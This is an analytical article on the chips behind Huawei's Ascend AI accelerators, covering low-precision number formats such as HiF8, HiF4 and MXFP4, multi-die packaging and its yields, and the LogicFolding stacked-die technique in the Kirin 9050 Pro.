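BF16 is a 16-bit format with a wider range but less precision than FP16. Some versions of the 950DT are slower. Huawei rates its Atlas 650E server, which has eight 950DTs, at 12.48 PFLOPS in MXFP4. That is 1,560 TFLOPS per chip, the speed of the version with 28 working cores.

Comparisons between chips often mix formats. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reports a Huawei executive as saying that the Atlas 350 card's 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4 is roughly 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has no FP4 arithmetic. The factor of 2.8 is close to the ratio of the two products' FP16 speeds, which are 425 TFLOPS for the Atlas 350 and 148 TFLOPS for the H20.

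Shorter numbers also take up less memory, which matters more for decode than faster arithmetic does. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 GB at 16 bits to about 35 GB at 4 bits. The 950DT can read the larger version in 35 milliseconds and the smaller one in 9, so a single user gets an answer up to four times as fast.

### FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets the power of two, and a fraction that sets the position between one power of two and the next. Extra exponent bits widen the range, and extra fraction bits reduce the rounding error. Eight bits are too few to do both well, so FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, with a maximum value of 448. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 fraction bits, with a maximum of 57,344. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes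 the usual FP8 training method, which uses E4M3 for the model's weights and the values passed between layers. It uses E5M2 for the gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the weights, because gradients vary much more in size.

MXFP8 and MXFP4 are number formats from an open industry standard. Both store numbers in blocks of 32 that share one 8-bit scale, which is a power of two. In MXFP4, each number is the scale multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. MXFP4 uses an average of 4.25 bits per number, including the scale. Small numbers lose precision when a block also contains a very large one, because the scale has to be big enough to represent the large number. If the largest number in an MXFP4 block is stored as 6, any number less than about one twenty-fourth of its size becomes zero.

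### HiF8

Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8, varies the split between exponent and fraction from number to number. A short code called the dot field gives the length of the exponent, and the fraction gets the bits that remain. Here is how the format stores 13.7:

1. In binary floating point, 13.7 is 1.7125 × 2³. It is positive, so the sign bit is 0.
2. An exponent of 3 takes two bits, and the dot field for a two-bit exponent is 01.
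3. The exponent's own sign is plus, which is 0. Its size in binary is 11, but the first digit is always 1, so HiF8 leaves it out and stores only the second. The exponent field is therefore 01.
4. Three bits remain for the fraction. The nearest available value to 0.7125 is 0.75, or 110.

The result is 0 01 01 110, which stands for 1.75 × 2³, or 14. A number like 700 has an exponent of 9, which takes four bits and leaves one for the fraction, so HiF8 rounds it to 768. Precision is best for numbers between about 1/8 and 16 and falls towards both ends of the range. HiF8 covers 38 powers of two, compared with 40 for FP16, 32 for E5M2 and 18 for E4M3, so one format can serve for both weights and gradients.

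Xu claims that HiF8 offers "a precision level close to FP16". Its range is close to FP16's, and in Huawei's tests so was the accuracy of the trained models, but it represents individual numbers much less precisely because it has at most 3 fraction bits, compared with FP16's 10.

Luo and colleagues tested HiF8 in simulation, by rounding numbers to values the format can represent and computing with them on existing chips. They trained 21 older kinds of network, mostly for images, in both HiF8 and FP16. The HiF8 versions scored between 0.31 points worse and 0.37 points better than the FP16 versions. YOLO-V3-Tiny, a small network for object detection, lost 1.67 points out of 16.63 until the researchers changed how they rounded its gradients.

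Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word. In eight training runs, on models of 350 million to 13 billion parameters, HiF8 changed perplexity by between −0.08 and +0.13. For T5-11B, for example, it rose from 7.40 to 7.53. These differences are small, but the runs were short, at 3 to 21 billion tokens (word fragments).

Converting a finished model to HiF8 is riskier. LLaMA-65B's perplexity rose only from 3.13 to 3.16, but OPT-66B's rose from 7.74 to 106.9, which makes the model useless. SmoothQuant, an established method for handling outliers, brought the perplexity back down to 7.92.

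### HiF4

The 950 does not have Huawei's 4-bit format, HiF4, which is due with the Ascend 960. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, designed it to limit the damage from outliers. It stores 64 numbers in a block with a shared 8-bit scale. Each group of eight numbers has an extra bit that can double the scale, and so does each group of four:

value = block scale × 2^(a + b) × element

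Here a and b are the two extra bits, and each element has a sign and a magnitude from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. With a block scale of 1, a group of four that contains a 7 has steps of 1, while a group of small numbers elsewhere in the block keeps steps of 0.25. Including the scales, the format uses 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, which uses blocks of 16.

On random test matrices, NVFP4 had 1.32 times the mean squared error of HiF4, and MXFP4 had 1.89 times. Luo and colleagues also estimate that adding HiF4 to an existing core takes about a third as much extra circuitry as adding NVFP4, and that HiF4 uses about 10 per cent less power.

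They then simulated both formats on already trained language models. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and eight benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 72.99 per cent at BF16 to 71.87 with HiF4 and 71.38 with NVFP4 and its usual extra scaling step. On the larger DeepSeek-V3.1, the HiF4 version scored almost a point higher than the original. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of that size are probably noise. The result for LongCat, a model with 560 billion parameters, is harder to dismiss as noise. NVFP4 lowered its average accuracy by 3.5 points and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 59 to 39, while HiF4 lowered the MMLU score by only about a point. These accuracy tests did not include MXFP4, the format the 950 has.

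### What the FP4 speed means for training

Luo and colleagues at Huawei write that MXFP4 loses so much accuracy when applied to both weights and activations that developers use it only for weights. The chip then has to convert the weights to a longer format before it multiplies, so the model takes up less memory but the arithmetic runs at the FP8 or FP16 speed rather than at 2,007 TFLOPS.

Training is harder still, because the gradients need rounding too. Taghian and colleagues trained three models on 50 billion tokens each, in three 4-bit formats and in BF16. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the table shows how much higher it was with each 4-bit format than with BF16.

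| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

Taghian and colleagues put more weight on how much correction each format needed than on the gap between HiF4 and NVFP4, which they do not treat as meaningful. MXFP4 needed three corrections to get these results: a random rotation that spreads outliers across many numbers, random rounding of the gradients, and a change to the block scale. HiF4 needed only the rotation. The corrections run at higher precision, and the peak speed does not account for the time they take. The comparison also put NVFP4 at a disadvantage, because Nvidia's own recipe keeps about 15 per cent of these layers at higher precision.

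These runs were also simulations, on the older 910B3, so they don't measure speed. Taghian and colleagues state that no Ascend chip supports MXFP4 natively, and Huawei's developer guide doesn't list it among the 950 cube unit's formats. Huawei's sales specifications are probably still right, since the company had been selling the Atlas 350 with an MXFP4 rating since March.

A rough calculation suggests that FP4 might add little over FP8 in training. In the Llama3-8B run, 77 per cent of the arithmetic was in 4 bits. If the rest stays at 16 bits, the cube units finish at most 2.4 times as fast as in an all-16-bit run. Using FP8 in the same layers would make them 1.6 times as fast, so FP4 is about 45 per cent faster than FP8. But MXFP4 left the loss 1.44 per cent higher. If loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of computing, as early studies of scaling found, making up that difference takes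 about a third more computing. That cancels most of FP4's advantage, even before counting the corrections. The difference in loss would probably widen in a run of normal length. For training on the 950, the FP8 peak of 1,034 TFLOPS is therefore the more realistic figure.

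## Putting several dies in one package

Better cores and shorter number formats get more arithmetic out of a given area of silicon. A designer can also use more silicon, but an ordinary die cannot be larger than about 850 mm², and on SMIC's processes most dies near that size probably have defects. Huawei therefore builds its accelerators from smaller dies that share a package. Adding dies raises an accelerator's peak speed without better transistors, but data moves more slowly between dies than inside them, and every added part can fail in assembly.

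### How designers get past the size limit

A standard lithography machine prints one rectangle of the wafer at a time, each at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Foundries leave narrow strips between the rectangles for the saw, and normally no wires cross them. But the American company Cerebras has TSMC run wires across the strips and uses most of a wafer as one processor. Cores on neighbouring dies then have as much bandwidth between them as cores on the same die, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025).

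Other designers cut the wafer up and reconnect the dies in the package. The cheapest way is to run wires through the substrate, the small circuit board at the base of the package, but these wires are so coarse that few fit along the edge of a die. A silicon interposer extends under all the dies and has much finer wiring. A bridge is a small piece of silicon with similar wiring that sits only under the facing edges of two dies. Dies connect to a bridge through microbumps, solder joints 30 to 60 micrometres apart, and *PlaceIT* (2025) estimates that this allows about ten times as many wires as the substrate alone. An interposer can be larger than 858 mm² because its wires are still coarse enough for a factory to stitch several exposures together.

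Assembly on an interposer goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer tests the dies on the wafer, cuts the wafer up and keeps only the dies that passed, called known-good dies.
2. A machine places the compute dies and memory stacks on the interposer, and heat melts the microbumps to join them.
3. Resin fills the gaps around the joints, so that they don't crack when the parts warm up and expand by different amounts.
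4. The packaging company grinds down the back of the interposer to expose the vertical copper connections inside it, then solders the interposer to the substrate.
5. It tests the finished package.

### Links between dies and wires on a die

A wiring layer on a die with a pitch of 80 nm has room for 12,500 parallel wires per millimetre, while a row of microbumps 40 micrometres apart has room for 25 bumps. A link can use many rows, but it still has far fewer wires than the die, so each wire has to carry more data. *CLIPGen* (2026) models such links at 48 billion bits per second per wire, while the Ascend 950's clock runs at less than 2 billion cycles per second. To reach such high data rates, a transmitter has to merge many slow signals into a fast one, and a receiver on the other die has to separate them.

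The link itself adds little delay. UCIe, an open standard for links between dies, limits the combined delay of the transmitter and receiver to 333 picoseconds at that speed, or about half a clock cycle on the Ascend 950.

Sending data between dies also takes fairly little energy. The links in CLIPGen's model use about 0.8 to 1.4 picojoules per bit over 30 mm. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) lists published designs that use only 0.19 to 0.52, but most of those are on 5 nm and 3 nm processes that Huawei cannot use. As a rule of thumb, a wire on the die uses around 0.1 picojoules per bit for each millimetre, so sending a bit across a large die can take as much energy as sending it to a neighbouring die.

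Transmitters and receivers also take up silicon. *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (2025) estimates that they use 18.4 watts and 22 mm² in an accelerator with 13.3 terabits per second of links over a silicon interposer, including those to memory. That area would be more than 5 per cent of an Ascend 950 compute die.

### The Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C package holds two compute dies of about 665 mm² each and eight memory stacks. Huawei could not have made the two dies as one, since their combined 1,330 mm² is far above the reticle limit. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives each die 24 cube cores, while *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 and a peak of 379 TFLOPS per die at FP16. Huawei may sell versions with different numbers of working cores, which would explain the difference.

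Each die has its own 64 GB of memory. The link between the dies carries up to 540 GB/s in total, according to *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues also measured how fast a die can reach memory outside its own. The first two rows of the table are peak figures from Xue and colleagues, and the last two are measurements by Hu and colleagues.

| What a 910C die reads from | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Delay (microseconds) |
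|---|---|---|
| Its own L2 cache | 7,860 | – |
| Its own HBM | 1,600 | – |
| The other die in the package | 210 | 0.2 |
| Another package in the same server | 170 | 0.7 |

The link to the other die has lower latency than the link to another package, but only about a quarter more bandwidth. If a die had to fetch half its data from its neighbour, the link would limit it to about 420 GB/s overall, roughly a quarter of the bandwidth of its own memory. By comparison, Nvidia quotes 10,000 GB/s for the link between Blackwell's two dies.

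The link may be slow because Huawei reused the die of the 910B, which had to work alone. Power probably isn't the reason, because even at 1.4 picojoules per bit, 540 GB/s takes only 6 watts. The delay of 0.2 microseconds is about 360 clock cycles at 1.8 GHz. Very little of that can come from the transmitter and receiver, so the rest is presumably the trip across both dies and the memory access itself.

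Software usually treats the two dies as separate accelerators. For example, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a setup that uses 160 packages as 320 separate accelerators for DeepSeek-R1 decode. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one shared expert. Each die holds one expert, so the 320 dies hold the 256 distinct experts, 32 duplicates that even out the load, and 32 copies of the shared expert.

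This arrangement works well for a model that has to be spread over hundreds of dies anyway. It is less convenient for a 100 GB model, which the program has to split between two 64 GB memories even though the package holds 128 GB.

### The Ascend 950 and its input/output dies

The Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each and two input/output (I/O) dies, which handle connections to other chips. The compute dies total about 800 mm², which would just fit on a single die. Huawei most likely split them to improve yield. At 0.2 defects per cm², only 20 per cent of 800 mm² dies would have no defects, less than half the share for 400 mm² dies. Packaging also lets Huawei use the same compute die in the 950PR and the 950DT and choose the memory for each separately.

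The 950's two compute dies work together much more closely than the 910C's. According to Lockwood's summary of Huawei's white paper, they share the L2 cache and one uniform memory, and the hardware keeps cached copies of data consistent. A program can therefore treat the package as one accelerator. This design should require a much faster link between the dies than the 910C's, but the summary doesn't give its bandwidth.

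Even when several dies appear to software as one device, some data will probably be farther away than other data, as it is on Nvidia's single-die Ampere and Hopper GPUs. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) describes how these chips are divided into partitions, each with its own cache and memory stacks. The hardware forwards writes between partitions so that programs can ignore the boundary, but this loses some speed.

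AMD's MI350 has eight compute dies, each with a private 4 MB L2 cache. When one die changes data that the others need, its cache has to write the changes back before they can read them, which adds delay (*Fleet*, 2026). Programmers who want full speed from the 950 may likewise have to keep related work on one die.

Moving I/O to separate dies saves scarce capacity on advanced processes. I/O circuits are largely analogue and have to drive signals over long wires, so they shrink much less than logic on a new process. AMD's latest server processors therefore combine cores made on a leading process with an I/O die made on an older 6 nm process, as *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026) describes. For Huawei, moving I/O to an older process leaves more of SMIC's N+3 capacity for arithmetic.

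Huawei has put several dies in one package since the start of the Ascend line. The original Ascend 910 had a 456 mm² compute die made on a 7 nm process and a 168 mm² I/O die called Nimbus, which TechInsights thinks was probably made on a cheaper 12 or 16 nm process. The compute die would have been 37 per cent larger if it had included the I/O circuits at the same size. According to Tom's Hardware, the package also held four memory stacks and two dummy dies, blank pieces that made the package more uniform.

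Off-package links take up more room on newer chips. The 950 has 72 lanes of 112 gigabits per second each, or about 1,000 GB/s in total in each direction. Most or all of these lanes are presumably on the two I/O dies. With separate I/O dies, data leaving the chip has to cross one more link, and the packager has to attach two more parts.

### Why package yield falls with every part

Testing dies before assembly makes a large difference. If a packager joined four untested dies that each had a 45 per cent chance of working, all four would work in only 4 per cent of packages. With known-good dies, the remaining risk is mostly in the assembly. If each part has a probability q of being attached successfully, and failures are independent, a package with n parts works with probability

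Y = qⁿ

| Success rate per part | Package yield, 4 parts | Package yield, 8 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 97% | 89% | 78% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |

When a package fails, its good parts are usually lost too, because the packager cannot easily separate them once the resin has set. If each part has a 97 per cent chance of working, 12 of the 400 parts in 100 four-part packages fail on average. About 11.5 packages don't work, so the packager loses 46 parts, 34 of them good. In 100 eight-part packages, 24 of the 800 parts fail, but the packager loses 173, including 149 good ones. The four-part design therefore wastes about 10 good parts for every 100 that ship in working packages, and the eight-part design wastes about 24.

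The 910C's ten main parts are two compute dies and eight memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of packages work, which would mean a yield of about 97.8 per cent per part. Huawei would then lose, on average, two memory stacks and half a compute die for every working 910C. The loss of the stacks matters more because Huawei has so few of them.

The simple formula is probably too optimistic for large packages. A bigger interposer bends more when heated, which can strain many joints at once, so q falls as the package grows. But UCIe includes spare wires for links with very fine bump spacing, so a single bad joint need not ruin the package.

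### What the Ascend 960 and 970 would need

Huawei has announced speeds for its next chips but not the number or size of their dies. In its 2025 roadmap, the 960 doubles the 950's FP8 speed to 2 PFLOPS, and the 970 doubles it again to 4 PFLOPS. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3. If its cores and clock stayed the same, it would need about 1,600 mm² of compute silicon, which could be four dies of 400 mm². N+4 fits about a fifth more transistors per square millimetre than N+3, so with the same cores and clock the 970 would need around 2,700 mm². That is seven 400 mm² dies, or four as large as those in the 910C. Better cores would reduce these areas.

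Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* argues that the 960 is not simply two 950s in one package. It cites the 960's new support for HiF4 and its interconnect bandwidth, which rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 TB/s. The new format suggests a new compute die. The bandwidth is weaker evidence, because with separate I/O dies Huawei could double the number of compute dies and leave the I/O almost unchanged.

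Huawei has also doubled the FP4 speed it plans for the 960PR, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The increase could come from more dies or from cores that do more FP4 operations per cycle. However, Huawei's figures for its next supernode, the Atlas 960E, still work out to about 3.9 PFLOPS per chip in FP4, close to the original target of 4.

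In mid-2025, the trade press reported on a Huawei patent application that describes a processor with four compute dies, apparently joined by bridges. Some reports linked it to a future "Ascend 910D", a name that does not appear in Huawei's roadmap. The application shows that Huawei has worked on a four-die design, but companies patent many things they never make.

Huawei's 960 supernode will use near-packaged optics, according to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026). The converters between electrical and optical signals will sit close to the processor package but not inside it, so Huawei does not lose a whole processor to a faulty converter.

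TSMC plans to go much further with its own packaging technology, CoWoS. Epoch AI gives maximum sizes of 5.5 times the single-exposure limit (roughly 4,700 mm²) in 2026, 9.5 times (roughly 8,200 mm²) in 2027 and 14 times (roughly 12,000 mm²) in 2028. A 970 with 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, eight memory stacks of about 110 mm² each and a few I/O dies would probably fit within the 2026 maximum.

Nvidia can use these larger packages too. Blackwell's two compute dies are already near the maximum size, and Rubin moves I/O to separate dies to make more room for arithmetic. Adding silicon will therefore let Huawei catch up only if its packages grow faster than Nvidia's.

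### Who can build these packages in China

Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of China's chip industry. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly for decades to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have built up scale and experience. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture of SMIC and JCET, specialises in advanced packages, including ones with silicon interposers. But much of the industry's older experience is with simpler packages. For its first Kunlun accelerator, Baidu had Samsung join the processor to two memory stacks on a silicon interposer, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology*.

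Epoch AI gives no capacity for the Chinese packaging lines, but we can use its production estimate to calculate roughly how many interposer wafers Huawei needs. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 21 interposers of 50 × 50 mm, which is large enough for a 910C. If all 1.5 million Ascends expected in 2026 used one, and 80 per cent of packages worked, Huawei would need about 7,400 interposer wafers a month. The true number is probably lower, because the 950 is smaller and half of the chips are 950PRs, which may not need a full interposer. Older factories can make these wafers, so they need not use SMIC's advanced capacity.

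Export controls cover only some of the packaging equipment. Epoch AI lists tools for cutting wafers as unrestricted and tools for thinning them as lightly restricted. The controls are tighter on tools for making the vertical connections through the silicon that a standard silicon interposer needs. These connections are made by etching holes and filling them with copper. The copper-filling machines are restricted, as are etching tools from the American company Lam Research, but etching tools from Tokyo Electron are not. Some bridges have no vertical connections, which may be one reason for Huawei to consider this kind of bridge.

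## Stacking logic dies with LogicFolding

Placing dies side by side makes the package bigger. Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, with vertical connections fine enough for a single circuit to span two layers. Huawei calls this technique LogicFolding. It first appeared in a phone processor in September 2026, and Huawei expects to use it in an Ascend chip around 2030.

### The Tau Scaling Law

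He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, introduced LogicFolding in May 2026 at an IEEE circuits conference in Shanghai. She presented it as one application of a broader principle, the Tau Scaling Law. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), she argues that chip companies should measure progress by how far they shorten delays rather than by how far they shrink transistors.

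Tau, written τ, is the time constant of a circuit. For a wire it is

τ = R × C

where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire takes up for each volt. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge or discharge the wire, and the resistance limits how quickly the charge can flow. A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so its time constant is four times as large. For example, a 1 mm wire with a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads has a time constant of 200 picoseconds, more than half a clock cycle at 3.1 GHz. Shortening the wire to 0.7 mm would halve that.

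Designers usually break a long wire into sections with small amplifiers called buffers, so that the delay grows only in proportion to length. But buffers take up area and use power. Finer processes make wire delay worse because thinner wires have more resistance. According to He Tingbo, the wiring around a transistor now causes several times as much delay as the transistor itself.

She extends τ from single transistors, which switch in picoseconds, to whole data centres, which may take seconds to respond. On this view, a faster network between chips reduces τ just as a shorter wire does. Each generation is supposed to divide τ by a factor α, which she puts at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. Since α can differ for every application, the rule is more of an engineering goal than a law that measurements could refute. Huawei's phone roadmap raises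 the processor's clock speed from 2.75 GHz in 2025 to 4 GHz in 2029, or 8 to 13 per cent a year, so most of the factor of 1.3 would have to come from other improvements.

Huawei's marketing blurs the difference between the principle and the technique. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that every phone in the series has a "Tau" chip. One of those chips is the Kirin 9030, but He Tingbo's table lists the Kirin 9030 Pro as planar, meaning it has a single layer of transistors.

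### Folding a circuit step by step

The first step is to partition the circuit. A digital circuit consists of registers, which hold values, and logic gates between them. In each clock cycle, a signal must travel from one register through several gates and wires to the next. The slowest such route, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. LogicFolding distributes the gates on critical paths over two layers, so gates that would be far apart on one layer can sit one above the other.

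Folding a square block into two layers, each with half the area, shortens its sides by about 29 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much wire it saves. He Tingbo reports about 30 per cent less wire in a representative processor core. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) gives later figures of a 20 per cent reduction for typical wiring in a core and up to 70 per cent on some critical paths.

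Next the factory makes the two layers as separate wafers and joins them face to face by hybrid bonding. Each wafer's surface has copper pads set into glass-like insulation, and the factory polishes it until it is almost perfectly flat. A machine aligns the wafers to within 0.5 micrometres and presses them together so that the insulation sticks. Heat then expands the copper until the facing pads fuse. Hybrid bonding uses no solder, so the pads can be much closer together than microbumps.

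The pads in the 2026 Kirin chip have a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, so about 444,000 fit on each square millimetre, roughly 700 times as many as with microbumps 40 micrometres apart. That comes to 54 million over the chip's 121 mm², close to TrendForce's figure of about 50 million. Only 10 to 15 per cent carry signals. Most of the rest presumably carry power or just hold the wafers together.

The pads are still farther apart than the wires they connect. The top wires on each die have a pitch of 720 nm and have to spread out to reach the pads, which takes up space and adds delay. He Tingbo calls the ratio of pad pitch to wire pitch the gear ratio. It is about 2.1 in the 2026 chip, and she wants to reduce it to 1. Huawei has test chips with a pad pitch of 1 micrometre and plans to reach 720 nm within three years.

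The stack also needs connections to the outside, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which run through the silicon of the lower die. Geekerwan, a hardware review channel, had a laboratory cut the Kirin chip open and counted about 80,000 of them. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the transistor-free zones required around the TSVs take up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area.

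Spare connections make up for faulty ones. He Tingbo gives a TSV failure rate below 100 per million and a repair rate of 99.9 per cent. A chip with 80,000 TSVs would have fewer than eight faulty ones on average, and fewer than 1 per cent of chips would have a fault that Huawei could not repair. Her claim of nearly 100 per cent yield is therefore plausible for the connections, but it does not cover defects in the dies.

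Timing is harder across two wafers than on one. The clock signal should reach registers in both layers at the same moment, but the transistors on one wafer may be faster than those on the other. If a signal arrives too early, it can overwrite a value before the next register has stored it. Huawei adjusts the clock on each finished chip to compensate, which by itself improves performance by more than 5 per cent. The smaller footprint also helps. In the representative core, the clock network needed less than half as many buffers, and differences in arrival time fell by 25 per cent.

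Most chip-design software optimises one layer at a time. Full folding requires software that can place every gate in three dimensions and check timing across the bond between dies. He Tingbo describes Huawei's internal tools as preliminary and calls better tools the most important investment of the next decade.

Power for the upper die has to pass through the lower one, and heat from the die farther from the cooler has to pass through the other. Both constraints are manageable in a phone.

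### What the 2026 Kirin chip achieved

He Tingbo's paper calls the first folded chip "Kirin 2026". Huawei sells it as the Kirin 9050 Pro and unveiled it on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a folding phone (TechNode, 2026). On 1 October Huawei added the Mate 90 Pro Max, which costs 9,499 yuan. Geekerwan published its teardown of that phone within days.

Huawei makes three main claims about the chip, all relative to the Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025. Transistor density rose from 155 to 238 MTr/mm², or 54 per cent, which Huawei rounds to 55. The clock rose by 13 per cent, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. The third claim is about the fast processor cores. He Tingbo's May paper gives a 41 per cent gain in power efficiency, while one abstract of her July revision, *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, gives a 41 per cent reduction in power at equal performance.

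These are different claims. A core that uses 41 per cent less power for the same work is 69 per cent more efficient, while a 41 per cent gain in efficiency would cut power by only 29 per cent. The revision's other measurements show that 41 per cent is the reduction in power. techsoda, in *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, reports that the core area shrank to 62.5 per cent of the previous generation's, and Electronics For You gives a 5.6 per cent fall in power density. Using 59 per cent of the power in 62.5 per cent of the area lowers power density by 5.6 per cent, as reported. A 29 per cent cut in power would have raised it by 13 per cent.

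The lower voltage is also consistent with the power saving. A circuit's switching power is proportional to its capacitance, its clock and the square of its voltage. Huawei lowered the core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which saves a third of the power at the same clock. Shorter wires and fewer buffers could account for the rest. Folding allows the lower voltage because the shorter paths make up for the transistors' slower switching at 0.9 volts.

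IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes die photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two dies of 120.65 mm² each. The previous Kirin 9030S measured 122 mm², so the footprint has hardly changed, and the reduction to 62.5 per cent must apply to the processor cores rather than the whole chip. Huawei now uses about twice as much silicon per chip. By Huawei's count, each square millimetre of silicon holds about 119 million transistors, down from 155 million.

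The upper die is probably made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower on the older N+2, though neither company has confirmed it. Most of the lower die is cache and input/output circuitry. In the fastest core, for example, most of the execution units are in the upper die and the caches are directly below them. The graphics processor, the NPU and the modem also span both dies. This division makes sense because cache and I/O gain less from a finer process and produce less heat than arithmetic circuits. But it also means the chip has little logic stacked on logic. He Tingbo wrote in May that the first version would fold only selected critical paths.

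It is hard to tell from the published benchmarks how much folding contributed to performance. According to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), Huawei claims 24 per cent more single-core and 52 per cent more multi-core performance than the previous tri-fold phone, which uses the 2024 Kirin 9020. That comparison skips a generation, and the higher clock alone would explain about 17 of the 24 percentage points. Bùi calls the results of Geekerwan's analysis impressive. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, estimates that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, down from four in the previous generation.

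Huawei has not published a yield for the chip. IT之家 reports one analyst's view that the yield may still be low, since only the most expensive phones have the chip. Price and product strategy could also explain that choice.

### Why heat is harder in an AI accelerator

Epoch AI assumes that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, which for the Kirin 9050 Pro is about 0.08 watts per square millimetre of footprint. The Ascend 950 card may draw up to 600 watts and has about 800 mm² of compute dies. If nearly all the power goes to those dies, they produce about 0.75 watts of heat per square millimetre, about nine times as much as the phone chip. Folding them into half the footprint would double the heat per square millimetre unless they used less power.

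The layers of wiring between the two dies contain a lot of insulation, which conducts heat much less well than silicon. A phone chip can run fast for a short time and then cool down, but an accelerator may have to work at full speed for weeks. The Kirin's lower die also contains mostly cooler circuits. If Huawei put Cube cores in both layers of an Ascend, both would run hot.

Supplying the current is also a problem. At 0.9 volts, the phone's 10 watts require about 11 amperes and an accelerator's 600 watts about 670. The accelerator needs roughly nine times as much current per square millimetre. If it used the same kind of TSV, each carrying the same current, the keep-out zones would grow from 8 to about 70 per cent of the lower die. He Tingbo proposes to supply power from the back of the chip and put voltage regulators in the package. Power could then enter at a higher voltage, which would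 require less current.

Huawei answered the objection about heat in September. He Tingbo (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, argues that most of a chip's energy goes into moving data, so shorter wires make it produce less heat. According to TrendForce, the folded Kirin used 66 per cent less power in its NPU, 58 per cent less in its graphics processor and 41 per cent less in its fast processor cores, at the same performance as before.

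The NPU result is the most relevant to accelerators, but shorter wires probably explain only a small part of the 66 per cent reduction in energy per operation. Huawei lowered the NPU's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which alone cuts energy per operation by 58 per cent. Only about 19 per cent less capacitance per operation is needed to account for the rest. The NPU could run at this voltage because its clock was 63 per cent slower. To maintain its throughput of 29 trillion operations per second, it had to do 2.7 times as much work per cycle.

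That takes more hardware. Power fell by 66 per cent and power density by 73 per cent, so the NPU's footprint must have grown by about a quarter. If it fills both layers, it uses about 2.5 times as much silicon as before. Any designer with spare silicon area can save power by running more units at lower speed. Folding makes room for the extra units, but an accelerator that used its second layer this way would run cooler without being any faster.

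If a designer uses the gain for speed, the heat problem returns. If the Kirin's fast cores needed the old 1.1 volts to run at 3.1 GHz, they would draw about as much power as the previous cores in 62.5 per cent of the area, so each square millimetre would produce around 60 per cent more heat. He Tingbo acknowledges the trade-off in her first paper, where she describes τ as "a time law, not a joule law".

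### What "1.4 nm-equivalent" means

Huawei aims for more than 400 MTr/mm² by 2031, a density it describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Fortune (2026) misleadingly reported this as a plan to start making 1.4 nm chips. SMIC's process would still determine the size of the transistors, and the density figure divides the number of transistors in all layers by the area of one layer. He Tingbo's paper gives 2031 as the target date in one passage, but in another it describes density rising towards 400 MTr/mm² between 2026 and 2035.

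Her formula is different from the one SemiAnalysis uses for SMIC's processes:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × row height)

For N+3, with a gate pitch of 57 nm and a row height of 228 nm, this gives 154 MTr/mm². SemiAnalysis gets 113 for the same process because it averages over two typical circuit blocks. On the SemiAnalysis scale, 400 becomes about 295. Techsoda attributes that target to SemiAnalysis and describes it as on par with TSMC's 1.4 nm-class process. The Kirin 9050 Pro's 238 converts to about 175, still below the 224 of the single-layer TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin.

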